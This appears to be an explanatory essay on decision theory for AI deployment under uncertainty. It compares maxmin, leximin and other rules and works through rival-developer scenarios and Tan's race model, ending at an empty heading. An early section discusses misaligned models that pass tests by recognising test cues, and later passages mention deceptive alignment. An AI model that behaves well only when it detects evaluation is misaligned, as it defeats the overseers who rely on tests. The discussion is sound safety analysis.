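# How rival developers' deployments change the worst case in AI deployment decisions

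## Why does refusing to deploy no longer guarantee a safe outcome?

An AI developer deploys a system when it puts the system to real use, either by selling access to it or by giving it work inside the company. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Small misalignments are common and mostly a nuisance, but the decisions discussed here concern systems capable enough that a misaligned one could do catastrophic, irreversible harm. A developer that cannot reliably tell whether such a system is aligned must choose under uncertainty, a problem long studied in decision theory. One cautious rule for such choices is maxmin (also written maximin), which is to take the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

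If only one developer in the world can build the system, maxmin leads it to hold the system back. This no longer follows when a rival might deploy a dangerous system anyway, because the worst outcome of holding back is then also catastrophic.

### Why testing may not settle the matter

Developers test their systems before release by setting tasks and looking for deception, sabotage and other warning signs. But a misaligned system that behaves well during testing gives the same results as an aligned one.

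*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turned this worry into a formal result. A hypothesis about a system's alignment specifies how the system behaves in every possible interaction, while a test covers only finitely many of them. Two hypotheses are equivalent under a given test if they assign the same probabilities to everything the evaluator could observe. If the system's behaviour can depend on a cue that goes along with testing, such as the phrasing of the prompts or an oddly tidy task, good results show only that it belongs to the class of systems that behave well under that test, some of which behave badly elsewhere. The result assumes that the system can pick up such a cue and that the evaluator sees only behaviour. The paper still treats tests as useful because they catch concrete failures, and failing a test is real evidence against a system, though passing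 is much weaker evidence in its favour.

The condition about cues seems to hold in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's main developments that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which makes reliable testing before deployment harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model might remark on a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore identifies the danger as models that recognise a test and also act on it, since their results may then not carry over to deployment.

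Running more tests of the same kind does not obviously help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what econometricians call identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that do not shrink as the sample grows. A standard example is a survey that some people refuse to answer. Doubling the number of people surveyed, at the same response rate, leaves the refusers' answers just as unknown. A system's behaviour outside the test setting looks like missing data of this sort. To learn about it, a developer needs either a different type of evidence, such as evidence from the system's internal workings, or an assumption that the system behaves the same way in use as it does under test, which is the point in doubt.

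### From missing evidence to missing probabilities

The developer then needs a number for the chance that its system is misaligned, but companies tend to describe risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's own models would contribute substantially to later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's 2026 article on Claude Mythos 5, the company's leading model at the time. These are considered judgements, but they concern catastrophic harm rather than misalignment as such, and a developer cannot multiply "low" by the size of a catastrophe to calculate the expected harm.

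Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, "ambiguity" or "deep uncertainty". The decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but has no credible probabilities for them. Frank Knight distinguished this from ordinary risk in 1921. Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists because any choice implies a probability, since a developer that deploys is acting as if the risk were below some figure. Choices do seem to imply probabilities, but inferring a probability from a decision gives no reason to trust it, and the developer wanted a trustworthy probability before deciding.

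Suppose that deploying is worth +10 if the system is aligned and −100 if it is misaligned, and that refraining is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of misalignment, the average result of deploying is 10 − 110*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A developer going by averages would therefore deploy if it could credibly put *p* at 5%, but not if it put *p* at 15%. If it could say only that *p* lies somewhere between 1% and 30%, the average could be anywhere from about +9 to −23, and it couldn't decide on that basis. It still could if the whole range were below 9%. Worst-case rules are meant for developers whose range is too wide for averages to decide the question.

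### The one-developer case

Some vocabulary is needed to apply maxmin exactly. A state is one complete way that the facts outside the developer's choice might be. With a single developer there are two states that matter: the candidate (the system awaiting a decision) is aligned, or it is misaligned. An option's floor is the worst outcome it can lead to across all the states considered. In the notation that Dominitz and Manski use, maxmin solves

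$$\max_{c \in C}\ \min_{s \in S}\ w(c,s)$$

where *C* is the set of options, *S* is the list of states and *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* in state *s*. The inner minimum finds each option's floor, and the outer maximum picks the option with the highest one. No probability appears anywhere in the formula.

The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced the rule in 1939 as the principle of minimising the maximum risk, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald (1950) built it into a general theory and called it a reasonable solution, in general, when prior probabilities do not exist or the chooser does not know them. Wald minimised the maximum loss, which is equivalent to maximising the minimum gain, as the formula above does. The rule's defenders, including the philosopher John Rawls, think it fits best when the chooser has no reliable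 probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum it can secure, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

With the payoffs already given, the single developer's choice looks like this:

| Option | Candidate aligned | Candidate misaligned | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +10 | −100 | −100 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refraining has the better worst case, so a developer following maxmin refrains. Raising the prize from +10 to +1,000 would not change that choice, because both worst cases would stay the same.

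### The premise behind the zeros

The result depends mostly on the two zeros in the bottom row. By writing 0 in both states, the developer assumes that a misaligned system harms nobody if it isn't deployed, which is fairly reasonable if we leave aside theft and use inside the company. Less obviously, the developer also assumes that once it decides against deploying, nothing else will happen that could make the world much better or worse. That is close to true by definition if there is only one developer, but if there are two, it depends on what the other one does.

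In April 2026, Anthropic at first withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public and gave it only to cybersecurity firms, so they could repair important software before attackers exploited it. The blogger thezvi explained in *Claude Mythos* that the reason was the model's skill at finding security flaws, not misalignment. Withholding the model kept it away from attackers, but could not by itself stop another developer from training and releasing a model with the same skills.

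A rival does not have to be reckless to deploy a dangerous system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes developers who value safety but deploy earlier or evaluate less than they would like, because they believe that going slower would leave them at a strategic disadvantage. The paper also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the commercial value of reliable products can favor caution. A rival's dangerous deployment is therefore possible but not certain. Under maxmin, that possibility is enough to remove the guarantee that refusing is safe, provided that the developer takes it seriously enough to include it in the list of states.

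### Adding a rival

Suppose one rival might stay out, deploy an aligned system, or deploy a misaligned one. The developer's own candidate could be aligned or misaligned, so there are six possible states.

| State | Deploy | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate aligned, rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Candidate aligned, rival deploys an aligned system | 7 | 4 |
| Candidate aligned, rival deploys a misaligned system | −100 | −100 |
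| Candidate misaligned, rival stays out | −100 | 0 |
| Candidate misaligned, rival deploys an aligned system | −100 | 4 |
| Candidate misaligned, rival deploys a misaligned system | −100 | −100 |
| **Floor** | **−100** | **−100** |

The worst-case payoff is now −100 whether or not the developer deploys. Refraining no longer offers the guarantee that was the reason to choose it, and maxmin alone can't break the tie. The only change is that the list of states is longer. The candidate is the same, and so are the payoffs in the states where the rival stays out. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that the chosen action can vary markedly with the specified list of states, even if the options, the values and the rule stay the same. They add that abstract decision theory leaves the list to the chooser, so a developer that has left its rival out can't rely on the theory to reveal the omission.

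The numbers are illustrative. They measure how the world fares, with 0 for a world in which nobody deploys. A catastrophe scores −100, and a second misaligned system doesn't make it worse. The positive numbers reflect the disputable view that the world does better with this developer's aligned system (10) than with the rival's (4), and that having both falls in between (7), perhaps because the two compete in wasteful ways. The rival would probably swap the 10 and the 4. Such disagreements don't affect the floors, which depend only on the −100s.

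Two assumptions in the table matter more. The first is that an aligned candidate gives no protection against a misaligned rival, which is why deploying still yields −100 when the rival is misaligned. The second is that the developer's choice doesn't affect what the rival does. If either assumption were false, the table's entries would change, possibly including the worst-case payoffs.

Restraint still has value despite the tie. Refraining averts a catastrophe in two of the six states, those where the candidate is misaligned and the rival does not deploy a misaligned system of its own. Deploying does better in two other states, but only by 10 and by 3. Maxmin ignores these differences because it compares only each option's worst outcome.

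### If the company counts its own position

A company might instead fill in the table with how it would fare itself. Decision theory allows this, since it takes the chooser's values as given. The results can differ a good deal from those of a table based on how the world would fare.

Suppose the company subtracts 20 for lost customers and influence whenever the rival deploys and it does not. Refraining then scores 0 if the rival stays out, −16 if the rival's system is aligned and −120 if it is misaligned. The worst case for refraining falls to −120 while the worst case for deploying stays at −100, so the tie is broken in favor of deploying, although the world is no safer. This shift comes entirely from counting lost market share during a catastrophe, which makes little sense if the catastrophe leaves no market. The penalty makes more sense for a disaster that most people and firms would survive.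 If the company instead assigns −100 to any catastrophe, regardless of who was ahead, the two worst cases remain equal.

Models of AI races have a parameter for how much a competitor minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one such model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which this parameter is called "enmity" and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the firm is as content with a rival's success as with its own, and at 1 it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the developer is sure that any system the rival deploys will be aligned, the two states with a misaligned rival drop out of the maxmin comparison. Refraining then has a worst case of 0 for the world, which is much better than the worst case of deploying. A company with an enmity of one half values the rival's success at −45, halfway between its own success at 10 and disaster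 at −100, so refraining still has the better worst case. The two worst cases are equal only at full enmity, so under maxmin a company's dislike of losing must be very extreme to cancel the case for restraint by itself.

Rules that weigh expected gains are more sensitive to the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe would hit both players alike. Because the loss appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting, and the advantage of being first determines the choice. A social planner, who adds up both players' losses, would wait longer than either of them. In the table, the loss also cancels out where the rival's system is misaligned, since both options score −100 there, but not where the candidate is misaligned and the rival stays out. Tan's conclusion depends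 on a race already under way, in which the opponent is expected to accelerate by default, so it doesn't apply to a developer that thinks its rival may stay out.

Companies often describe their competitive position as a means to safety. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", a line from the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Taken at face value, this is a claim about outcomes for the world, so it belongs in the world's table. If leadership only makes a good outcome better, it widens the gap between the 10 and the 4, but the worst case remains −100 whether or not the company deploys. To establish that deploying has a better worst case, the company would have to show that its lead prevents a rival's misaligned system from causing a catastrophe and that its own system is not misaligned.

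## When does maxmin favour deploying, refraining or neither?

On the six-state table, maxmin favours neither deploying nor refraining, because both have a worst case of −100. The developer can look for a tie-breaker among the better outcomes. It can also ask whether the two worst cases are really equally bad, or whether it knows enough to put limits on the probabilities.

### Looking past the worst outcome

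Ties of this kind are a familiar weakness of maxmin. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) gives the example of five workers sharing out five tasks, where maxmin judges each arrangement by its least satisfied worker. Maxmin ranks two arrangements equally even though three workers are equally satisfied in both and the other two are happier in one of them. Some researchers call this the "drowning effect" because a bad result common to both options drowns out their other differences.

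The best-known repair is leximin, short for lexicographic maximin. It lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares them position by position until they differ. For the six-state table the line-up is:

| Option | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 7 | 10 |
| Refrain | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The options first differ at the third-worst outcome, which is −100 for deploying and 0 for refraining, so leximin picks Refrain. If the developer instead lists each distinct outcome only once, deploying has −100, 7 and 10, and refraining has −100, 0 and 4. The worst outcomes tie, and the second-worst are 7 for deploying and 0 for refraining, which favours Deploy. Leximin's choice of Refrain therefore depends on counting the states that end in catastrophe, of which there are four for deploying and two for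 refraining.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) proposes a different tie-breaker. Min-then-max compares the worst outcomes and, if they are equal, compares only the best ones. Here the best outcomes are 10 and 4, so it picks Deploy. Nehama designed the rule for games in which players know nothing about each other's preferences. Suppose a man and a woman are trying to meet on a street, and he will go to one end or the other. Wherever she goes, the worst outcome is that they miss each other, so maxmin allows her to wait in the middle, where he never goes. Min-then-max sends her to one of the ends, which is plainly sensible. The rule seems less sensible for a developer, because pursuing the best case by deploying means accepting catastrophe in two more states.

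*Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (Barberà and Jackson, 1988) studies the protective criterion, a rule that ignores every state in which the two options score the same and compares their worst outcomes in the remaining states. In the six-state table, the two states with a misaligned rival drop out because both options score −100 there. The worst remaining outcome is −100 for deploying and 0 for refraining, so the rule picks Refrain. Fortemps and Pirlot prove that this rule is equivalent to a test of regret, which fits the developer's problem well. Where refraining does worse, the outcome is still 0 or 4, far above the −100 that refraining averts in other states.

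### Should the number of states matter?

Nothing in the table makes its six states equally likely. Someone else could have listed five states or fifty, so the result of a rule that counts states may depend on an arbitrary choice about how to list them.

Nehama illustrates the problem with Alice, who wants to go to a concert with Bob but doesn't know whether he will choose Bach or Stravinsky. She gets 2 if they meet at Bach, 1 if they meet at Stravinsky and 0 if they miss each other. Using leximin, she compares (0, 2) for Bach with (0, 1) for Stravinsky and chooses Bach. Splitting the state in which Bob chooses Stravinsky into two, according to which football team he supports, changes the comparison to (0, 0, 2) for Bach and (0, 1, 1) for Stravinsky, so she chooses Stravinsky. Bob's football team is irrelevant to the concert, and Nehama considers a rule that depends on it ill-defined.

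The classic argument against counting is from Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. They tried to describe choice under complete ignorance, where no information singles out any state and there is no fixed list of states to begin with. One of their conditions is that dividing a state into duplicates, or merging duplicates, must not affect the choice. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thought this condition captured complete ignorance better than any other. The remaining conditions look harmless: relabelling the states must not matter, an option at least as good in every state must not rank lower, and the rankings must be consistent with each other. All the conditions together imply that only an option's best and worst outcomes can matter.

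A simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) makes it possible to see why. Here it is with a catastrophe at −100 and a success at 10:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| C | −100 | 10 | 10 |

A and B each give the same result in states 1 and 2, so the chooser can merge those states. A then gives −100 and 10, while B gives 10 and −100. Since labels don't matter, A and B are equally good. B and C also differ only in labels, so they are equally good too, which makes A as good as C. Any option with a worst result of −100, a best result of 10 and another result in between falls between A and C, so it must be equally good as well.

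If a developer accepts these conditions and follows maxmin whenever the worst outcomes differ, it can compare only the best outcomes when the worst outcomes are equal. In that case, it can deploy or stay undecided, but it cannot strictly prefer refraining. Nehama proves that min-then-max is the most decisive rule of this type.

However, the conditions imply that A and C are equally good, even though C is better in state 2 and no worse in any other state. Most people would insist that C is better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turned this conflict into an impossibility theorem. No rule can ignore the splitting of states, treat states symmetrically, rank options consistently, keep its rankings when someone adds another option, and always prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse. Maxmin fails the last of these requirements.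 Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, replies that several of the requirements are controversial and that letting the splitting of states matter isn't obviously terrible.

Maskin offers a principle that supports the opposite conclusion from Arrow and Hurwicz's. Adding states in which all the options lead to the same outcome should not change the choice. Maskin shows that this principle, combined with strict dominance and some other conditions, leads either to leximin or to its optimistic mirror image, and a mild assumption of pessimism then selects leximin. The principle seems very reasonable for a developer facing a rival. In two of the states, the rival's misaligned system causes a catastrophe whatever the developer does, so those states shouldn't decide the developer's choice. Without them, the worst outcomes are −100 for deploying and 0 for refraining, and plain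 maxmin picks Refrain. Min-then-max violates the principle because it picks Refrain without those two states and Deploy with them, which is a serious objection to using it here.

The counting problem also does not affect leximin on this table. Deploying is catastrophic in every state where refraining is, and in two others, so it has more −100s however finely the states are divided. The problem returns if deploying can prevent a rival's catastrophe. Suppose there are only two states. In one, the candidate is aligned and would stop a misaligned rival, so deploying scores 10 and refraining −100. In the other, the candidate is misaligned and the rival stays out, so deploying scores −100 and refraining 0. The worst scores tie at −100, so leximin compares the next-worst, 10 and 0, and picks Deploy. If the developer then splits the second state to distinguish two ways its candidate could be misaligned,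 deploying has two −100s and refraining has one, so leximin picks Refrain.

The protective criterion ignores such splits and treats this example as a tie either way. But it can rank three or more options inconsistently. Fortemps and Pirlot compare options scoring (0.8, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). The rule treats the first as equal to the second and the second as equal to the third, but ranks the first above the third. A developer choosing only between deploying and refraining won't have this problem, but one that is also considering a limited release might. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, accepted such inconsistencies. They found that if indifference need not carry over from one pair to the next, the extreme outcomes still take priority, but outcomes in particular states can be a secondary consideration.

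The tie-breakers disagree, but if the six-state table is right, the case for refraining is stronger. A developer that deploys because of min-then-max has to regard catastrophe in four states as no worse than catastrophe in two, and has to base its choice on states it cannot influence.

### When the worst cases are not equally bad

The table scores every catastrophe at −100. Suppose the developer thinks a catastrophe caused by the rival's system would be somewhat worse than one caused by its own, perhaps because it expects to notice trouble sooner and leave more people able to recover. It therefore scores the rival's catastrophe at −110.

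The threat from a rival doesn't by itself favour deploying. In the six-state table, the rival's misaligned system does its damage whether or not the developer deploys, so the worst outcome of each option falls to −110 and the two remain tied. The case for deploying also requires pre-emption, meaning that the developer's deployment stops the rival from deploying or makes the rival's system harmless. With pre-emption, the worst outcome of deploying is a catastrophe from the developer's own system, at −100, while the worst outcome of refraining is still −110, so maxmin favours deploying.

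Maxmin favours deploying only if both assumptions hold. If pre-emption works but all catastrophes score −100, the floors are equal again, because the developer's own system might be misaligned. Pre-emption also has to be certain, since deploying has a floor of −110 too if the developer lists even one state in which the rival's misaligned system causes a catastrophe despite the deployment. Even when both assumptions hold, the choice depends uncomfortably on a 10-point difference between two disasters, which few people could estimate with any confidence. A developer that scored the rival's catastrophe at −90 instead would refrain, with or without pre-emption.

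Two misaligned systems might also do more damage than one. If that outcome scores −120 and the developer's deployment does not stop the rival from deploying, the worst case is −120 for deploying and −100 for refraining, so maxmin picks Refrain. Extra damage is plausible for disasters that a society could partly contain, because a second misaligned system would strain its defences. It is less plausible for human extinction, after which a second system could do no further damage. If two misaligned systems interfered with each other and did less harm than one, the tie would remain, because deploying still scores −100 when only one of the systems is misaligned.

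### Putting limits on the probabilities

A general objection to maxmin is that one far-fetched state can determine an option's worst case. Schwarz imagines finding a plastic bag in a park. A companion offers you a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials written on it in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. Under maxmin, you should refuse, because accepting could lose you a penny. A developer makes the same mistake if it includes a state merely because it is conceivable. Developers usually know a bit more than what is conceivable. A developer may be unable to say that the chance of misalignment is 12% and still be confident that it is below 30%.

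Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) worked out a rule for this intermediate position in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They begin with an experiment devised by Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture. No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on black from the known urn seems to put the chance of black in the other urn below one half. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances must add up to 1.

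Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have a set of probabilities in mind and judge each bet by the least favourable one. If someone thinks that the unknown urn could have between 30 and 70 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth only $30 on average in the worst case, against $50 for the known urn. Writing $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of plausible probability distributions over the states, the rule is

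$$\max_{c \in C}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\,[\,w(c,s)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under distribution *P*, and the other symbols are as in the formula for maxmin. If the set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary averaging. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes ordinary maxmin, because one of those distributions makes the worst state certain. The single developer whose average from deploying ran from about +9 to −23 would go by the −23 and refrain.

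The theorem behind maxmin shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if they were following the rule. The most distinctive condition, which concerns hedging, is that someone indifferent between two gambles must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. The theorem doesn't specify which probabilities belong in the set, so a developer who chooses the set's limits carelessly can still get almost any answer.

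### How safe would the developer's system have to be?

The rule makes it possible to ask how unlikely misalignment would have to be before deploying reduced the danger from both systems together. The following derivation and its numbers are illustrative and come from no source. Suppose that the developer cares only about avoiding catastrophe, and that a misaligned system always causes one if someone deploys it. Let

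- *p* be the highest plausible chance that the developer's own system is misaligned,
- *r* be the highest plausible chance that the rival's system is misaligned,
- *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the developer refrains, and
- *q′* be the chance that the rival deploys if the developer deploys.

If *q* and *q′* are uncertain too, the developer uses the highest plausible value of each. Suppose also that the two systems' flaws are independent, so the developer can't learn about one system's flaws from the other's.

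If the developer refrains, catastrophe requires the rival to deploy a misaligned system, and the risk is *qr*. If it deploys, either its own system is misaligned, with chance *p*, or its own system is fine but the rival deploys a misaligned one, with chance (1 − *p*)*q′r*. Deploying has the lower worst-case risk if *p* + (1 − *p*)*q′r* is less than *qr*, which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{(q-q')\,r}{1-q'r}$$

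Take *r* = 0.4, *q* = 0.9 and *q′* = 0.2. The rival will probably deploy if the developer holds back and probably won't if it goes ahead, so pre-emption is strong though not certain. The threshold is 0.28 divided by 0.92, or about 0.30. If *p* is 0.2, the risk is 26.4% from deploying and 36% from refraining, so a developer that wants to keep the risk down should deploy. Keeping *r* and *q* the same, the threshold falls quickly as pre-emption gets weaker:

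| Chance that the rival still deploys (*q′*) | Highest *p* at which deploying does not raise the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

Developers sometimes defend deploying by saying that others will do it anyway. If that is literally true, the rival is as likely to deploy either way, as in the bottom row. Then *q′* equals *q*, the numerator is zero, and any chance of misalignment in the developer's own system adds to the danger. The defence works only if deploying makes the rival less likely to deploy. If deploying instead prompts the rival to hurry, *q′* is higher than *q* and the threshold is negative, so even a system known to be aligned would increase the total risk.

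The threshold can never be higher than *r*, so deploying can lower the risk only if the developer's system is safer than the rival's. Normally it has to be safer by some margin. The threshold equals *r* if and only if the rival is certain to deploy when the developer refrains and certain not to when the developer deploys.

When the benefits of an aligned system are counted alongside the risk of catastrophe, they can justify deploying beside a rival that will probably deploy anyway, but only if the system is very probably aligned. With the payoffs from the six-state table, *r* at 0.4 and a rival that is 90% likely to deploy whatever happens, deploying has a higher average payoff than refraining as long as *p*, the chance of misalignment, is below about 4%. The single developer in the earlier example could accept a chance of up to about 9%. The limit is lower in this case mostly because the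 rival's own aligned system would already provide part of the benefit.

### If both systems have the same flaw

It is doubtful that AI systems fail independently when companies build them in similar ways. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that when any leading model turns out to be badly misaligned, other developers should explain why they don't expect the same in their own models, because the suspected causes are not specific to one company's methods. These causes include a training reward that fails to capture what the developer wants, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different alignment techniques fail in the same circumstances, and argues that estimates of catastrophic risk should account for this overlap.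 The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and compares techniques rather than companies, but two companies using the same technique would presumably share its weaknesses.

Consider the extreme case in which the two systems are either both aligned or both misaligned, and the rival is certain to deploy. Only two states remain:

| State | Deploy | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems aligned | 7 | 4 |
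| Both systems misaligned | −100 | −100 |

Deploying is never worse than refraining and sometimes better, which makes this the clearest case for deploying that the table's payoffs allow. The two options still tie under maxmin, but leximin, min-then-max and the protective criterion all favour deploying, as does an ordinary average unless the developer is certain that the systems are misaligned.

The case for deploying is also fragile. The catastrophe no longer affects the comparison, which now depends only on the judgement that the world does better with both systems (7) than with the rival's alone (4). The rival would score its own system alone at 10, and with that score refraining is never worse. If two misaligned systems cause more harm than one, refraining has the better worst case. And if the rival might not deploy, there is a further state in which deploying scores −100 and refraining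 scores 0.

A shared flaw weakens the safety argument for deploying before a rival. Let *p* be the chance that both systems have the flaw, and *q* the chance that the rival deploys if the developer refrains. Deploying carries a risk of *p*, whatever the rival does, and refraining carries a risk of *qp*, which can't be higher. With *p* at 20% and *q* at 90%, the risks are 20% and 18%. Deploying adds little danger here, but it can't remove any, because the developer's own system would cause a catastrophe whenever the rival's would have. A developer who argues for deploying first on safety grounds therefore has to believe that the rival's system may have faults that its own lacks.

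Partial overlap can help that argument. In the earlier example, with *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.4, if the rival's system has every flaw the developer's system might have, plus others of its own, the risk from deploying falls from 26.4% to 24%, while the risk from refraining stays at 36%. The effect depends on how often the rival's system would be misaligned when the developer's is not, which can't be calculated from the two separate probabilities alone.

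### Tan's race to deploy first

Tan's model of a winner-takes-all race shows how strong the pressure to pre-empt can become. The players are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. They go by averages rather than worst cases. Let *V* be the value of the AGI, *π* the chance that it is aligned, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The leader, who deploys first, and the follower can expect

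$$L = (1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F = S\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines and drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], which does not depend on *D*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Tan's. Suppose the follower gains nothing from the AGI, the chance of alignment is 80%, deploying costs 8, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Leading is then better than following if the AGI is worth more than 10, but the leader doesn't break even until it is worth 35, because of its own expected loss from catastrophe. At a value of 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so each player would rather deploy at a loss than let the other deploy.

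Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 10 to 35, the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the break-even value rises to 60 but players still start to pre-empt at 10, so the region widens from 25 to 50. (Tan's proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the proof makes the intended result clear.) The social planner, who counts both losses, would deploy only above 60 in the original example and above 110 in the more dangerous one. Tan concludes that a bigger potential disaster doesn't slow the race. A limited accident that made everyone more worried wouldn't slow it either, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

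The result depends heavily on what happens to a player that waits. Tan's follower faces the same chance of catastrophe as the leader, because the other player has already deployed. In the notation used above, the rival certainly deploys if the developer doesn't (*q* = 1), certainly doesn't if the developer does (*q′* = 0), and has an equally risky system (*p* = *r*). Deploying and refraining then carry the same risk of catastrophe, so the choice depends on the prize.

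If a player is even slightly unsure that the rival will deploy, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that a player who waits gets 0 if the rival stays out. With a value of 20 and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, waiting is worth −20*q* on average and deploying is worth −12, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 60%. If the loss is 1,000, waiting is worth −200*q* and deploying is worth −192, so *q* has to be above 96%. The larger the catastrophe, the surer a player has to be that the rival will go ahead. Tan contrasts this race, which is already under way, with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players can still decide whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, but only someone who already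 knows that a race is unstoppable can rely on Tan's.

The comparison also leaves out the extra safety research that waiting might allow. In the model, more safety research raises the chance of alignment, with diminishing returns. But the payoffs for leading and following refer to the same moment of deployment, so they don't include this benefit of waiting. A player using maxmin on Tan's payoffs would not race. The leader's worst outcome is −*D* − *I* and the follower's is −*D*, so following is better in the worst case, though only by the cost of deploying.

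Tan also considers players who believe that their own system is safer than the rival's. These players have an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals *D* times the difference between the two systems' chances of alignment. With the same illustrative numbers, and an 80% chance of alignment for the player's own system against 70% for the rival's, the premium is 10. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. A larger catastrophe therefore speeds up this race, because it gives players who trust themselves more than their competitors a stronger reason to deploy first.

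### Changing the payoffs

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. The first is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. Since the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel out when a player compares deploying first with following. In the illustrative example, a liability of 100 raises the point at which players start to pre-empt from 10 to 35, and a liability of 200 raises it to 60, where the planner would put it. The larger figure follows Tan's double liability rule, which requires a payment of twice the catastrophe's cost to one player.

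No company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, so the rule works best as a guide for disasters that are severe but survivable. A smaller liability still pushes in the right direction, but there is some experimental reason not to expect too much of it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often kept choosing unsafe development even when they personally faced a substantial risk from it, especially when it offered a chance to catch up. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are better evidence of the pull of competition in general than of how any company would respond to a particular liability.

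The timing of the payment is a harder problem, because nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe. Tan therefore wants the developer to post the money in advance and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. But in Tan's formula the developer pays if its system is misaligned, while under this scheme it pays if its system is uncertified. The two conditions are equivalent only if certifiers can tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. If a misaligned system can pass the available tests, a developer could get the certificate, keep its money and still cause the catastrophe.

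The other remedy is a windfall clause, under which a company agrees in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. This would raise the follower's share *S* and reduce the loss from coming second. In the example, the follower would need about 42% of the value for players to wait as long as the planner would like. The required share rises with the size of the catastrophe but stays below one half, the point at which nobody gains by going first. Unlike liability, a windfall clause doesn't require anyone to judge whether a system is safe, but it relies on the winner of a race for what Tan describes as total dominance to honour the agreement afterwards.

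Tan gives verification a supporting role. Independent audits and monitoring of computing hardware could show a developer that its rival is still far from being able to deploy. The developer could then ignore the race for a while and deploy only when deployment was worthwhile in its own right. But the same measures could show a lagging developer that its rival was about to finish, and prompt it to rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a developer is less alarmed to learn it is behind.

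## Can two cautious developers reason each other into a race?

So far we have treated the rival's behaviour as a fact outside the developer's control, like whether the candidate is aligned. But the rival is making a decision too, perhaps by the same cautious rule. If each developer prepares for the worst the other might do, they could end up in a race neither wants.

### The RAND model

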